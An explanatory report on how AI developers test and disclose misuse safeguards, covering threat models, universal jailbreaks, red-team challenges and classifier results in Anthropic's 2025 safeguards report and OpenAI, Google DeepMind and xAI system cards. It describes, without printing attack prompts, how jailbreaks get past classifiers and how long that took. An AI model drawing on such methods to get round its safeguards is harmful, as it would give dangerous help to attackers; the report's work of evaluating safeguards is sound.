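# How AI developers report the testing of their safeguards, and what a published threat model should specify

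## Safeguards, their evaluation and threat models

Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. A model that can explain a laboratory protocol to a student can also explain it to someone who intends harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, measures to stop people from getting harmful information or actions from a model, and publish claims about how well they work. These claims usually appear in a system card (some companies call it a model card), a report that a developer publishes with a model about its tests and safeguards.

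System cards cover two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, for instance whether it can work out why an experiment with a virus failed. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the safeguards stop people who should not have that help from getting it. Developers often test safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat them. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request its safeguards should block.

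A single bad answer is rarely enough to do serious harm, so red-teamers look mainly for a universal jailbreak, one that works for most harmful requests in a domain. Definitions vary. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests leading companies' models, uses the term for attacks that work "across a range of malicious requests". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and requires the jailbreak to produce the same response that unrestricted access to the model would.

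### Three kinds of safeguard

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by the point at which they work. System safeguards act on people who already have access, as when a chatbot declines to tell a user how to make a nerve agent. The refusal may come from the model's own training or from a classifier, a separate model that blocks or flags inputs or outputs it classifies as harmful. Access safeguards keep people from reaching the system. For example, a company may check identity documents before it opens an account. Maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. A company might pay an outsider for reporting a new jailbreak, then retrain its classifier to recognise it. The Institute leaves out security against theft of the model itself.

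Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that checks customers' identities, trains its model to refuse harmful requests, and runs one classifier on each request and another on each answer. If a user keeps making suspicious requests, the developer suspends them, then warns them, then bans them, and in bad cases reports them to the authorities. It also pays for jailbreaks, including on black markets if the price falls to what an amateur might spend, and updates its models every 24 hours to resist new jailbreaks.

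These measures fail in different ways, which complicates testing. If the developer kept banning its red-teamers, they would spend their time reopening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer tell red-teamers when they would have lost an account and add a time penalty. The size of the penalty is based on a separate team's attempts to get around the identity checks. In its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing safeguards both individually and together, because components that work in isolation can still fail in combination.

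Access safeguards also address a problem that content filters cannot solve. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the same request can be harmless from one person and harmful from another, so a developer that looks only at the text will block some legitimate users and let some attackers through, however strict its filter is. The share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks is its false-positive rate. One way to block fewer legitimate users is trusted access, which gives vetted users (such as a vaccine laboratory) a model with fewer safeguards.

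### The threat model

In computer security, a threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want to obtain, what access and resources they have, and which attackers the defence does not cover. Machine-learning researchers adopted the idea in their work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system err, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels that an image classifier mislabels. By 2019, researchers in that field had repeatedly proposed defences that others soon broke. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) attributed much of this to poor evaluation and asked anyone proposing a defence to state the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

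An attacker's goal may be to cause any error or a specific one, such as making a scanner classify a malicious program as harmless. A threat model must also limit the attacker's capabilities, because an attacker who can rewrite the model's parameters can defeat any defence. For images, the usual limit is that the altered input $x'$ must stay within a small distance of the original $x$, written $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, which can mean that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows the whole model, to "black-box", where the attacker can only send queries or has similarly restricted access.

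Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A defender may keep a small secret, as cryptographers keep keys, as long as it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

The main reason to publish a threat model is to make claims about a defence falsifiable. If a developer never specifies which attackers the defence is meant to stop, it can dismiss any successful attack as one it never meant to stop. If the claim is instead read as a promise to stop every attacker, it is false from the start. Likewise, someone who beats a defence by means that its threat model excludes has learned something useful about its limits, but has not broken it.

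The three-part definition remained in use. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used it later the same year, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) applied a similar definition, which explicitly includes the attacker's computing effort, to language models. In robotics, *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that attack success rates measured under different threat models are not directly comparable.

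The perturbation limit $\epsilon$ has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot, because an attacker can type anything at all. The limits that matter are the attacker's skill, money, time and access. In their example, Clymer and colleagues specify a "novice" attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count only attempts that last more than two weeks. These figures are placeholders, but a red team can use them to decide whom to imitate and when to stop.

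### "The model refuses 99% of harmful requests"

A company that publishes only its model's refusal rate leaves out most of what a reader would want to know, starting with who made the requests. If the testers typed their requests plainly, the figure describes how the model treats people who don't try to get around its safeguards. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A model could therefore refuse 99% of plain requests and answer most of the same requests once an expert had reworded them. In the Institute's tests, better safeguards took more effort to break. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that bypassed one system's safeguards against biological misuse. Bypassing those of another system, released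 six months later, took over seven hours and required a new attack.

A company may also use different safeguards for the same model in different products, such as a chat window and an API, the interface through which software sends requests. Differences between companies are large too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) put the time to break recent models at about 30 minutes for some providers and five hours for others. Users can download the parameters of open-weight models, cheaply remove the trained refusals and run the models without any classifier.

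The number of attempts an attacker can make matters just as much. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would have a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once, and 300 attempts would raise that to 95%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal, so these figures probably overstate the safeguard's strength. The refusal rate does not reflect this learning. It also does not reflect account bans, which may stop an attacker after a few suspicious requests, well before the hundredth attempt.

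Clymer and colleagues measure time instead. Say a novice gets $Q$ requests a day answered by a model without safeguards and needs $r$ of them, which takes $r/Q$ days. Safeguards add $E(r)$, the total time spent evading them. The model of risk then assumes that

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q),$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the chances of causing the harm without and with safeguards, given the time invested. The attacker ends up with the same chance of success, only later. If 200 requests at 10 a day take 20 days, and evasion costs another 40, the question becomes how many people would keep going for 60 days. A universal jailbreak is so damaging on this account because, once somebody has it, further requests cost almost no extra evasion time. From these quantities the developer estimates uplift, meaning how much the model's help raises a person's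 chance of causing the harm. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it says little about harms that take only a handful of requests. Still, it asks for a measurement that bears on the risk, which a bare refusal rate does not.

The last gap, and perhaps the easiest to overlook, is the kind of output. If 10 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a test set concern pathogens, a model that answers those 10 and refuses the rest scores 99%. The example is artificial, but safeguards can vary by topic. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. It also matters what counts as an answer. The AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. A test set of only harmful requests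 also can't show whether a model refuses harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

### The change of argument in 2025

Until 2025, a vague sentence about refusals did limited harm because companies did not rely on it to justify release. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers largely relied on "inability" arguments, meaning they argued that the model could not do the dangerous task even without safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the simplest kind is based on inability. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the case has to rest on measures that prevent their misuse, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out.

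METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that by March 2025, twelve AI companies had published policies on how they would test for severe risks and mitigate them, including with safeguards on deployed models. Early that year, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold, and Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger protections.

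Between May and August 2025, four AI companies began saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, enough to give extremists (though not states) substantial help towards a weapon. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), a blog post of 27 August, lists the announcements: Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI's about ChatGPT Agent in July, and, in August, Google DeepMind's about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and a similar one from xAI about Grok 4. The companies released the models anyway, arguing that safeguards would block the misuse and that security would keep extremists from stealing the models.

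The companies said that summer only that their models might be dangerous, and Stein-Perlman argues that they had never shown the previous generation to be harmless. He also considers misuse through an API a smaller problem than stolen models or models that pursue goals of their own. But there was evidence that models could help non-experts with dangerous work. In a study by the AI Security Institute, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

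The new argument is harder for people outside the companies to check. Sampling can't prove that every attack will fail. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately. Safeguards can also weaken after release, when many more people probe them and share what they find.

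### Six questions

A reader can use the same six questions to assess a system card, a proposed standard or a law. The first three ask for the threat model and the last three ask for the evidence. The questions overlap with the five steps the AI Security Institute recommends to developers, and they are less detailed than the full list of items a published threat model should contain.

1. Who is the attacker? An answer gives skill, money and time, and names the attackers whom the safeguards are not expected to stop.
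2. Through what access? The unit here is the deployment configuration: a given product or API, for given users, with given safeguards switched on. One model can have several.
3. Which outputs should the safeguards block? "Harmful content" is too broad to test. "Step-by-step help with producing a listed pathogen" is something a red team can try to obtain.
4. How did the developer test this? It matters whether the testers adapted their attacks to the safeguards, how long they had, and whether they faced the safeguards that real users face.
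5. What was the result? A success rate needs its number of attempts, and a time needs the skill of the person who took it. The false-positive rate belongs here too.
6. Who outside the company checked? An outside group may have run the attacks itself or only read the company's account of them. The AI Security Institute accepts either role for third parties, and suggests that developers publish their justification, redacted where necessary.

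## Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" such a model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company had met this requirement. Anthropic redacted the public version but left in enough test results for readers to check some of the reasoning.

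### The attacker

The attacker in Anthropic's threat model is an individual or group with a basic background in science or engineering. Anthropic expects a weapons project to take such people weeks or months and require answers to dozens of questions. It developed the threat model with the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and other experts. It does not specify the attacker's budget or team size, so a red team imitating this attacker would have to guess both.

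An attacker who needs dozens of answers needs a jailbreak that keeps working. Anthropic therefore concentrates on "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work across many questions and preserve most of the detail and accuracy of the model's answers. It treats both properties as matters of degree. It also counts only the harm that AI adds to what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023.

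Anthropic's main analysis provisionally covers only attackers who use the model over weeks or months. The company is not confident about how likely it is that someone could draw up a detailed plan in a few sessions and then carry it out without the model, but it thinks people with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. It also claims less protection against routes to CBRN weapons other than the ones it focused on. It doesn't disclose which routes it focused on, so readers can't tell how much this leaves out.

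### What the classifiers block, and for whom

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers that check both requests and answers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a companion report, explains how the company built them. These Constitutional Classifiers are named after the constitution that staff wrote to sort uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but related to the threat. Staff generated artificial examples of each category and trained language models on them to block the harmful exchanges and let the rest through.

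At launch, these classifiers covered only biological weapons, as Anthropic notes in a footnote. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic therefore relied on the model's refusal training and the company's older measures. A reader who saw only the main claim about robustness to CBRN misuse would probably not realize this.

Some customers have trusted access, which exempts them from the classifiers. Anthropic manually checks that each organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules. It monitors exempted customers and can switch the classifiers back on. The May 2025 documents do not give the number of exempted users.

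Anthropic also published little about its safeguards in individual products. Its policy required it to document how its models would meet the safeguards standard when a partner, such as a cloud company, hosts them. Anthropic did this internally but withheld the documentation as confidential. It published no separate attack results for its chat product, its API and its partners' services.

### The public challenge

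Before the release, Anthropic invited the public to attack an earlier set of classifiers, which it had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get a guarded model to answer eight such questions. A grader scored each answer against a rubric of details that an unguarded model often includes, and gave the participant feedback.

Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50. The 339 excludes anyone who failed on the first question, so the success rate among everyone who tried was below 1.2%. The hours matter more than that rate because once one person publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else can use it.

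The effort spent on later questions better indicates how universal the jailbreaks were. Participants who had already answered seven questions still spent at least three hours of active work on the eighth, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback. Clymer and colleagues treat further requests as almost effortless once somebody has a universal jailbreak, but that was not yet true of these jailbreaks. A real attacker would also lack the grader's feedback, and a novice might not recognise a wrong answer without it.

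Anthropic also summarises an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, in which 405 invited red-teamers spent over 3,000 estimated hours on a prototype. None of them found a universal jailbreak that drew out about as much detail as an unguarded model gives on most of the target questions. The hours average a little over seven per invited person, though some will have worked far longer. The four people who succeeded in the public challenge each needed more than four times that average. The two tests used different classifiers, but the study may have found no such jailbreak partly because many testers stopped early.

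Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Such a rate depends on which attacks the testers included, whereas the challenge let people keep inventing new ones.

### Checking a sentence against its table

Anthropic argues that even successful jailbreaks yield worse answers than an unguarded model gives, and cites the rubric scores from the challenge as evidence. It writes that unguarded answers scored "consistently much higher" than jailbroken ones, and it published the scores, so readers can check this claim.

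| Question | Pass mark | Unguarded answers, mean | Jailbroken answers, mean | Unguarded minus jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 8.25 | 6.2 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 5 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers score about 4.8 and the unguarded ones about 7.0. The claim therefore holds on average, but not for question 2, where the jailbroken answers scored higher. This is probably because the jailbroken mean includes only answers that passed, while the unguarded mean includes all answers. The pass mark was 4 and the unguarded mean for question 2 was 4.4, so the mean of the passing jailbroken answers had to be close to 4.4 or above it.

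On six of the eight questions, the jailbroken mean is within 0.2 points of the pass mark. Anthropic suggests this is because participants moved on as soon as they passed. The scores therefore reflect where Anthropic set the pass marks, and they don't measure how good a jailbroken answer might have become if the participant had kept going. Readers couldn't have learned this if Anthropic had published only the sentence.

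### The uplift trial

In an appendix, Anthropic describes a small trial that provides better evidence that jailbreaks degrade answers. In the trial, 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience had up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search, a second group of eight also had a model without safeguards, and the remaining eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

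The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, which shows that the trial could detect a model's help. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between them, even though it had given the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems at the start.

However, a trial with eight people in each group can easily miss a moderate benefit, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that there is no difference. The trial also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming the result applies to others. It lasted days, while the threat model concerns projects that take weeks or months.

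### The classifiers that Anthropic deployed

The most serious limit, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that people attacked earlier classifiers than the ones the company deployed. The production classifiers are smaller, to save computing costs, and Anthropic aimed for fewer false positives. Either change could make them easier to beat. The challenge also covered chemical weapons, while the classifiers at launch covered biological weapons, and Sharma and colleagues had found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others. Anthropic adds that jailbreakers were not used to classifiers at the time and will get better at attacking them.

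To connect the old results with the new system, Anthropic ran automated tests on the release candidate. It disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques to make 10,000 examples, and the release candidate blocked 99.7% of them. Anthropic also replayed successful attacks from testing of an early version. The classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of attack stopped 93.1% of these attacks, and the release candidate stopped 98.3%.

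This is reasonable evidence that the new classifiers are no worse against old attacks, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who studied them and adapted. Any fixed test set has this weakness, because a defender can train on known jailbreaks and score well on them.

Anthropic also reports that its classifiers block 64.6% of items in WMDP and 72.3% in the Virology Capabilities Test, two published tests of hazardous knowledge. Anthropic did not aim for 100% because both tests exclude the most dangerous questions. The classifiers blocked all the material from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack.

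Before launch, people attacked the newer classifiers through a bug bounty that paid for jailbreaks and through other red-teaming. Anthropic says they found "several" methods, that most of these produced badly degraded answers, and that it had effective fixes. It does not report how many people took part, how many hours they spent or how often they succeeded. For the system customers used, Anthropic published percentages on fixed sets of prompts. The figures of 33 and 50 hours are for a system it never deployed.

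The report also gives no overall false-positive rate for the deployed classifiers. The closest figure comes from an experiment on repairing them. Staff took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split them by date, and had a language model write variations on the older half. After training on these variations, the classifiers let through 0.53% of the newer attacks instead of 11%. But they also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. That is a high refusal rate for a biologist, though ordinary users would rarely ask such questions. Anthropic thinks it can reduce the rate with more harmless training examples.

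### From test results to "sufficient"

Anthropic considers seven ways an attacker might get sustained help, and worries most about jailbreaks that anyone can find by searching the internet. It expects effective ones to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. It bases this estimate partly on its judgment that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that few people have a reason to look, because the classifiers block so little. The company also pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks and hires firms to watch forums and black markets. Once it learns of one, it can retrain a classifier in under an hour and test it in another one or two, although deploying the new version may take days.

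If the estimate is right, an attacker working on a 60-day project would have a working jailbreak on at most six to twelve of those days. That would be a serious obstacle for someone whose experiments keep failing and who needs advice each time, but a minor one for someone who can save up questions and ask them all in an afternoon. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that attackers need help spread over time, and Anthropic concedes some uncertainty about this. It thinks its classifiers would also reduce the risk from short interactions, but it is less confident of that.

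Anthropic judges the other routes unlikely. An attacker would have to find or buy a private jailbreak well before bounty hunters and others discovered it. Anthropic calculates that the top reward pays a skilled tester $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. If a black market paid more, testers would have less reason to report what they found, and the company commits to looking for signs of this. The remaining routes are abuse of an exemption, theft of the model for the attacker's own use, theft by someone who then distributes it, and harmless-looking questions that add up to something harmful.

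Anthropic promises to repeat the assessment at least once a year. If it learns of a change that could undermine the argument, a designated officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The forecast of one day in five to ten is useful because later events can show it to be wrong.

### The qualitative standard and the redactions

Anthropic interprets "robust" to mean that it has identified the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in their way. It uses this interpretation because, it argues, nobody can yet set an acceptable level of risk and show that they are below it. There are no real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons from which to estimate the probability of an attack or its damage. Anthropic rejects two more demanding readings, covering every path and stopping every attempt, because its policy does not clearly require them and also calls for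 "proportional" measures.

I would not call a qualitative standard unreasonable in itself, since an invented probability would only look more rigorous.

 But "significant obstacles" is a bar whose height Anthropic sets for itself, and it gives no test result that would have counted as failure.

Anthropic says it made redactions because the internal version contains proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that staff were still refining. In the companion report, it adds that it withholds the specific threats it prioritised to avoid making attempts at misuse more likely.

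The redactions support the criticism that the public report is not a full safety case. A safety case has to connect its evidence to its conclusion, and here the threat model provides much of that connection. Anthropic writes that its published summary does not fully describe or defend the threat model. Its policy required "a compelling case" that it had mapped the threats sufficiently, but in the appendix that matches each requirement to evidence, Anthropic says only that the details for this one are internal. An outsider can follow the argument from "attackers need weeks of help" to "these safeguards are enough", but has to take the first claim on trust. Anthropic also does not show how it got from 33 hours of red-teaming to one day in five to ten, whereas Clymer and colleagues at least propose a calculation that links testers' time to risk.

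In the report's favour, it states its main assumptions and explains which ones would weaken the conclusion if false. The unredacted version may also answer some of these objections.

### What Anthropic has published since

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safeguards policy. The old version listed seven criteria for safeguards, including red-teaming to demonstrate that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to extract dangerous help consistently. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the safeguards and discusses their effectiveness. The company also commits to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, but does not specify how it will measure robustness. It had come to find fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, although it says in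 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old standard pushed it to develop the classifiers.

The first of the new reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is more open about how the safeguards work in practice. The exemptions cover up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere. A version for the US government, for people with security clearances, also runs without required classifiers. The company names biological agents with pandemic potential as its priority and explains why it worries less about chemical weapons. It also discloses that it had de-emphasised offline monitoring because the results were not useful enough to act on. In 2025 it had presented this slower analysis of past traffic as one of its layers of defence.

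Anthropic had forecast that a universal jailbreak would be publicly available on one day in five to ten. The record was better than that, as Anthropic knew of none that had been publicly available since May 2025. However, it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately, and it was still working on the latest. The forecast was based partly on fixing jailbreaks quickly, so the good record may be due more to the difficulty of finding them, or to luck, than to Anthropic's fixes.

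The February report contains less about testing. Anthropic had changed its classifiers repeatedly, and it says it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before a significant change. It published no scores from these bounties and referred readers to the pre-release evidence of May 2025. It also entirely redacted one of the routes to misuse.

Another gap came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the second Risk Report revealed that the classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with and rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people were involved, and the outside vendors who vetted them often did so poorly. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. When Anthropic later searched the conversations, a model flagged 1,197 as high risk.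 Most came from the company's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a sample of the red-teaming ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

None of the seven routes in the 2025 report covered these contractors. Even excellent test results would not have revealed the problem, because it concerned access to the model, not the strength of the classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

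Outsiders have checked parts of this work. External red-teamers attacked the classifiers, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers helped uncover vulnerabilities. Version 3.0 of the policy requires an outside review of the company's whole argument only when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers models that could dramatically accelerate research. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request such a review. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, notes that the trust had not done so, though he praises the company for disclosing failures it could have kept quiet. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this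 section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review did not cover the safeguards against weapons.

In October 2026, an update to Anthropic's public safety goals reported a test of an automated red-teaming system (Anthropic, 2026). The company compared the system with the people in its bug bounties, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. Unlike the 2025 challenge, this test used classifiers that Anthropic had deployed. The result also makes the 33 hours a doubtful guide to future attacks, because those were hours of human work and an attacker with a similar system would need far fewer of them.

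## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI disclosed in 2025

The three other companies that announced possibly dangerous biological capabilities in the summer of 2025 described their safeguards in their system cards, not in a separate report like Anthropic's. OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code for the user. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) followed on 1 August and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 7 August.

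xAI, Elon Musk's company, took longer. In May, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* mentioned that xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety report. In July the company released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, about six weeks after the release.

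Newer models have replaced the ones these cards describe. The cards' answers to the six questions follow, with the companies' own words in quotation marks.

| Question | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | "novices" and "experts", over "weeks or months"; no budget | Same threat model | "low-resourced actor"; details withheld "To prevent misuse" | "a hypothetical terrorist group"; no skill, money or time |
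| Through what access? | "100% of Agent production traffic" | ChatGPT, and in the API "developers, and their end users" | Absent, apart from "rate limits" | "Grok 4 API and Grok 4 Web" |
| Which outputs? | "Biological Weaponization" and "High Risk Dual Use Biology" | Same categories | Help that would "materially assist with CBRN attacks" | Help with "critical steps" that another document lists |
| How tested? | Experts, outside groups, and novices who took "two 60 minute quizzes" | Several campaigns, one of "~380 hours" | "universal and query-specific jailbreaks"; no testers or hours | "thousands of queries", with unnamed jailbreaks |
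| What result? | Monitor caught 83.8% of hard cases; seven universal attacks, "all patched" | One jailbreak beat every layer and "is being patched" | Absent | Answered 0–1% of harmful requests; nothing on the filters |
| Who checked? | FAR.AI and the AI Security Institute | The same two, Gray Swan and the US government's CAISI | "specialist independent groups", with results on capabilities only | Absent for these safeguards |

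That August, Zach Stein-Perlman compared the companies in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He called OpenAI's outline of its safeguards reasonable and its evidence decent, though short of a full safety case. He found almost no information about safeguards in Google's card, and complained that xAI had not explained what its "filters" were or how well they worked. His website, aisafetyclaims.org, collects such claims in a scorecard, but he had not yet updated parts of it for GPT-5 and recent news about xAI. The cards mostly support his judgements, though he was slightly too hard on Google and xAI.

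### OpenAI's two attackers

OpenAI described two "pathways" to biological harm. In the first, its model helps a novice acquire or make a known biological threat. In the second, which outside experts raised, the model helps someone who is already an expert. The second pathway covers more skilled attackers than Anthropic's threat model, which assumes a basic scientific background. Like Anthropic, OpenAI published no figure for the attackers' money or team size.

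OpenAI and its advisers decided what to block by mapping the steps by which someone might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus. They called a step "critical" if failing at it would badly delay an attacker or make them give up, if it was common to several types of attacker, and if AI could play a central role in helping with it. OpenAI concluded from this work that an attacker would need to keep probing the model for weeks or months. It did not publish the steps.

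It did publish the categories it uses to sort answers. The worst is help that has almost no legitimate use, such as disguising an order for DNA so that a supplier's screening misses it. The next is anything that meaningfully helps someone design, grow or deploy a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine. The third is general explanations, which the model may provide. A red team could work from these definitions, which are the most specific in the four cards.

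### What the monitor's scores mean

Two models check every conversation with ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier passes anything about biology to a slower model, which categorizes it and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI tested the slower model on difficult examples that biologists had labelled, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. It caught 83.8% of the harmful examples (its recall), and 64.7% of the examples it flagged were harmful (its precision).

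Neither number is the false-positive rate. To get that rate, a reader also needs the share of harmful examples in the test set, $\pi$. With recall $r$ and precision $p$, the false-positive rate is

$$f = r \cdot \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless examples if half of all the examples were harmful, and about 11% if a fifth were. OpenAI did not publish $\pi$, the share that were harmful, so readers can't tell which rate is closer to the true one. OpenAI said it had accepted more mistaken blocks to catch more dangerous content. The monitor should wrongly flag ordinary biology questions less often than harmless examples in a set full of borderline cases, but OpenAI gave no figure for ordinary questions.

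Multiplying the layers' failure rates also doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often both would fail. The model gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of difficult prompts from experts, and the monitor missed 16.2% of its own difficult cases, so the product is about 2%. But the two test sets differ, and the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, whereas a jailbreak that disguises the subject of a conversation could get past both.

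### How people tested ChatGPT agent

OpenAI asked 16 experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates to look for universal jailbreaks. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it either fixed each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it doesn't report how many fell into each group or how many hours the red-teamers worked.

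FAR.AI, a research group that tests AI systems, spent 40 hours on the product and found three partial weaknesses. The AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. Its testers could read OpenAI's policy text and the monitor's reasoning, so they knew more about the defence than an ordinary attacker would. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against attackers who have such knowledge. OpenAI patched all seven attacks, but had not yet given the Institute the updated system for further testing when it published the card.

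In a separate test, people with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on making abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax, one with ChatGPT agent and one without. Experienced red-teamers had already tried out the method. The average score on abrin was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, it was 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without it.

OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the effect exceeded that size and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values so close to 1 are evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Later in the card, OpenAI states the result more strongly, writing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". It uses this to argue that people are unlikely to get far by collecting harmless-looking answers across many sessions. An hour-long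 quiz can't test that, and it is a poor substitute for the weeks or months in the threat model.

OpenAI's main claim was also stronger than its evidence. It wrote that with the safeguards in place "users cannot cause severe harm" by the two pathways, then acknowledged, more believably, that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after release. Still, NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the card's detail and the extent of the outside testing. I think that praise is fair by the standards of July 2025.

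### GPT-5 and the API

GPT-5 was the first model that OpenAI released through its API while treating it as possibly dangerous in biology. OpenAI had to monitor both the developers who build applications and the people who use those applications, and it could not always tell which had made a harmful request. It introduced a field called safety_identifier, in which a developer can label each user so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole application.

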